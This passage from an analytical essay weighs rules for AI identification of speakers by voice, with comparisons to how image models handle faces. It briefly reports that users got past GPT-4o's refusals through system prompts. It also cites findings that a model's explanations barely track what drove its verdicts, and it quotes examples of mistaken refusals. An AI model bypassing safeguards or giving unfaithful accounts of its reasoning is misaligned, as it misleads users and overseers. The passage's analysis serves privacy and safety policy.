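The researchers also checked whether the reports gave the real reasons for the verdicts. For each of 600 pairs, they estimated which three acoustic properties had most influenced the verdict. The reports mentioned 52.3% of those properties, but also 49.6% of the top three for a different pair chosen at random, so their content depended little on what had influenced the verdict. Naming the influential properties in the prompt made no difference. Yet 82% of the numbers in the reports were correct, so a lawyer could confirm most of the measurements and still learn very little about why the model had reached its verdict. Baali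 and colleagues advise against using the system in legal settings unless qualified phoneticians inspect its analysis.

One of their results points to a better design. A separate program measured each voice and passed the figures to the language model as text. For one pair, with average pitches of 146.4 and 356.1 hertz, the model reported both exactly. When it received the same measurements as learned numerical codes instead, it reported 111.2 and 206.2. A developer could therefore have a validated system calculate the LR and pass it to the general-purpose model as text, together with the population and the test results, so that the model would only have to explain it.

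Even this design would seldom give an LR. People upload many kinds of recordings to a chatbot, and Morrison and colleagues recommend that an examiner stop when no suitable test exists. The chatbot would usually have to reply that no test covers that kind of recording, so for most users the LR rule would amount to a refusal with a more informative explanation.

### The dilemma behind refusal

The main argument for refusal is that any name the model gives endangers somebody, either the speaker if the name is right or a person who never spoke if it is wrong.

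The employer trying to trace a whistleblower shows how the two risks change as models improve. One of 20 people gave the anonymous interview, and the employer compares it with recordings of all 20. Let x be the harm of exposing her, w the harm of wrongly matching one colleague, and e the EER. The expected harm is

(1 − e)x + 19ew

The table measures harm in units of w. In one column exposure is as bad as a false match, and in the other it is 50 times as bad:

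| EER | Chance of exposing her | Colleagues wrongly matched | Harm if x = w | Harm if x = 50w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.6% | 77% | 4.3 | 5.1 | 43.0 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.95 | 1.9 | 48.5 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.19 | 1.2 | 49.7 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 50 |

A more accurate model does less damage if exposing the whistleblower and wrongly matching a colleague are equally harmful, but more damage if exposure is more than 19 times as bad. It could easily be that much worse if the whistleblower would lose her career and the colleague would face one awkward meeting. Both risks are reasons to refuse this employer today, but with a perfect model only the risk to the whistleblower would remain.

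The two halves of the dilemma give different advice on other requests:

| Request | Because the answer may be wrong | Because the answer may be right |
|---|---|---|
| Name an anonymous caller | Refuse until errors are rare | Refuse at any accuracy |
| Name a politician in a broadcast | Refuse until errors are rare | No objection, since she spoke publicly |
| Compare two clips for a legal dispute | Use a tested system | Little objection if a court oversees it |
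| Caption a family dinner | Show "unknown speaker" when in doubt | No objection from people who agreed |
| Search an archive | Treat matches as leads | Depends on whose voices it holds |

So the dilemma fully applies only when a speaker has not agreed to be named and has something to lose. Both blanket refusal and the enrolled-only rule prevent the model from identifying an anonymous caller for the user, but the enrolled-only rule also allows names in the dinner captions, so the dilemma doesn't favour blanket refusal.

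The whistleblower case counts against the likelihood-ratio (LR) rule. A well-calibrated LR of 10,000 for her voice would expose her almost as surely as naming her. The forensic standard protects people from mistaken or overstated matches, but it was never meant to protect the anonymity of someone a system matches correctly.

### How image models treat faces

Developers of image models have already had to choose between such rules. In 2023 GPT-4 could recognise people with a Wikipedia page, according to Biometric Update. OpenAI held the feature back partly because some places require consent for the use of biometric data. ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities* describes a stage at which the model would identify only public figures. That exception seems to have disappeared by September, when OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* came out. OpenAI reports that the model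 refused to identify people more than 98% of the time in tests with photos of celebrities, politicians and its own employees. Anthropic's *Vision*, a current guide for developers, also says that Claude refuses to name people in images.

OpenAI's reversal is only weak evidence that a public-figure rule can't work, since consent laws may have influenced it more than any practical difficulty did. He et al. point out that people can often switch off a camera but can't so easily avoid speaking, which is a reason to be at least as careful with voices as with faces.

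Meta's smart glasses show how a rule based on stored faces can gradually loosen. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* describes NameTag, an unreleased feature in an app with more than 50 million downloads. NameTag would have compared the faces the glasses saw with faceprints stored on the user's phone. But the code allowed Meta to update those faceprints, and it would have saved unrecognised faces to a folder marked "pending". Meta removed the code days after the report, according to Quintin and Alajaji (2026) in *VICTORY*, an article for the digital rights group EFF.

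A captioning app could likewise end up keeping every dinner guest's voice in case somebody named them later. An enrolled-only rule for voices should therefore let people enroll only their own voices and require the app to delete unmatched voices when the conversation ends.

### Objections to refusal

One argument against refusal is that it withholds little, because anyone can already download free software that verifies speakers more accurately than a chatbot. The speaker encoder inside CoLMbo-SV is public and has an equal error rate of 0.34% on VoxCeleb1's original list, compared with 22.6% for GPT-4o.

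The usual argument for refusal is getting weaker. It holds that asking a chatbot takes less effort than installing software, so refusal stops some people from acting on impulse. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* comes with public code and trains each model on one graphics processor, so downloadable chatbots that compare voices on request may soon be common.

Free speaker encoders can name a voice only if the user supplies a labelled sample of each possible speaker, whereas GPT-4o named public figures from a single clip because it had learned their voices in training. Refusing to name people from the voice alone therefore withholds something the free encoders don't offer, but they can already compare two clips, so refusing to do that is mostly an inconvenience. Refusal also inconveniences legitimate specialists less because good dedicated software is available, and they would choose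 it anyway.

He et al. object that users can easily get around refusals, as they did with GPT-4o by using system prompts. People who use the ChatGPT app don't write its system prompt, so this result is better evidence of what developers can do than of what a stalker using the app can do. It is still a serious problem, since a developer could build an app for stalkers.

The narrower rules differ in how easily a user could talk the model out of them. A model trained to name only public figures in public speech has to rely on the user's word that a clip came from the radio. Software can enforce the enrolled-only rule more firmly. A separate program compares voices with the enrolled samples and writes names into the transcript, and the language model receives only that text. Whatever the user says, the program cannot name anyone whose voice isn't enrolled. This follows the principle of least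 privilege that He and colleagues recommend. A user may still enrol someone without permission, which is why the checks on consent matter so much.

A rule that other people's misuse made necessary may harm disabled people, as happened with faces. Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, used GPT-4 to describe photos. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), the company acknowledged that blurred faces and missing descriptions were "frustrating and disappointing". ID Tech Wire reports that Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester, had called the image feature "extraordinary" and was disappointed when it stopped describing faces. David Redmond describes heated arguments in Facebook groups, where some users blamed Be My Eyes for the change.

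OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4V card that it hoped one day to let blind people identify others as sighted people do. The same standard is useful for voices. Hearing people recognise their relatives, their friends and some famous people, so a woman with phonagnosia can fairly ask for the same. The enrolled-only rule lets a model identify her relatives and friends, and a public-figure rule could add famous people if models became accurate enough. Hearing people can't name a stranger from his voice, so equal treatment doesn't require a model that can, either for her or for deaf people who read captions. Refusing to identify even enrolled relatives would make things harder for deaf people and people with phonagnosia, and it would protect nobody, since the relatives had agreed.

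The last objection, that adults should decide for themselves what to ask, is convincing when the answer affects nobody else. *OpenAI Content Policy Misapplication Archive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, collects refusals that its author considers mistaken. In one, a user uploaded a famous religious artwork and asked who it showed, and ChatGPT replied that it wouldn't identify real people in images, including religious or historical figures. A model that declined to name a long-dead president in a famous recording would be just as unhelpful. Adults should also be free to have their own voices labelled.

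When a user asks who an anonymous caller is, the caller bears most of the risk and has no say. The user's freedom to take risks doesn't extend to risks that fall on someone else. The user's choice may also be uninformed, because an answer alone doesn't show how often the model is wrong.

The people on the recordings therefore need a say in setting the rule. Agarwal said in 2023 that OpenAI wanted its policy on faces to be a two-way conversation with the public. A developer could do the same for voices by publishing its proposed rule and error rates, then asking for comments from people who use captions, people who have reported wrongdoing anonymously and people whose calls prisons record.
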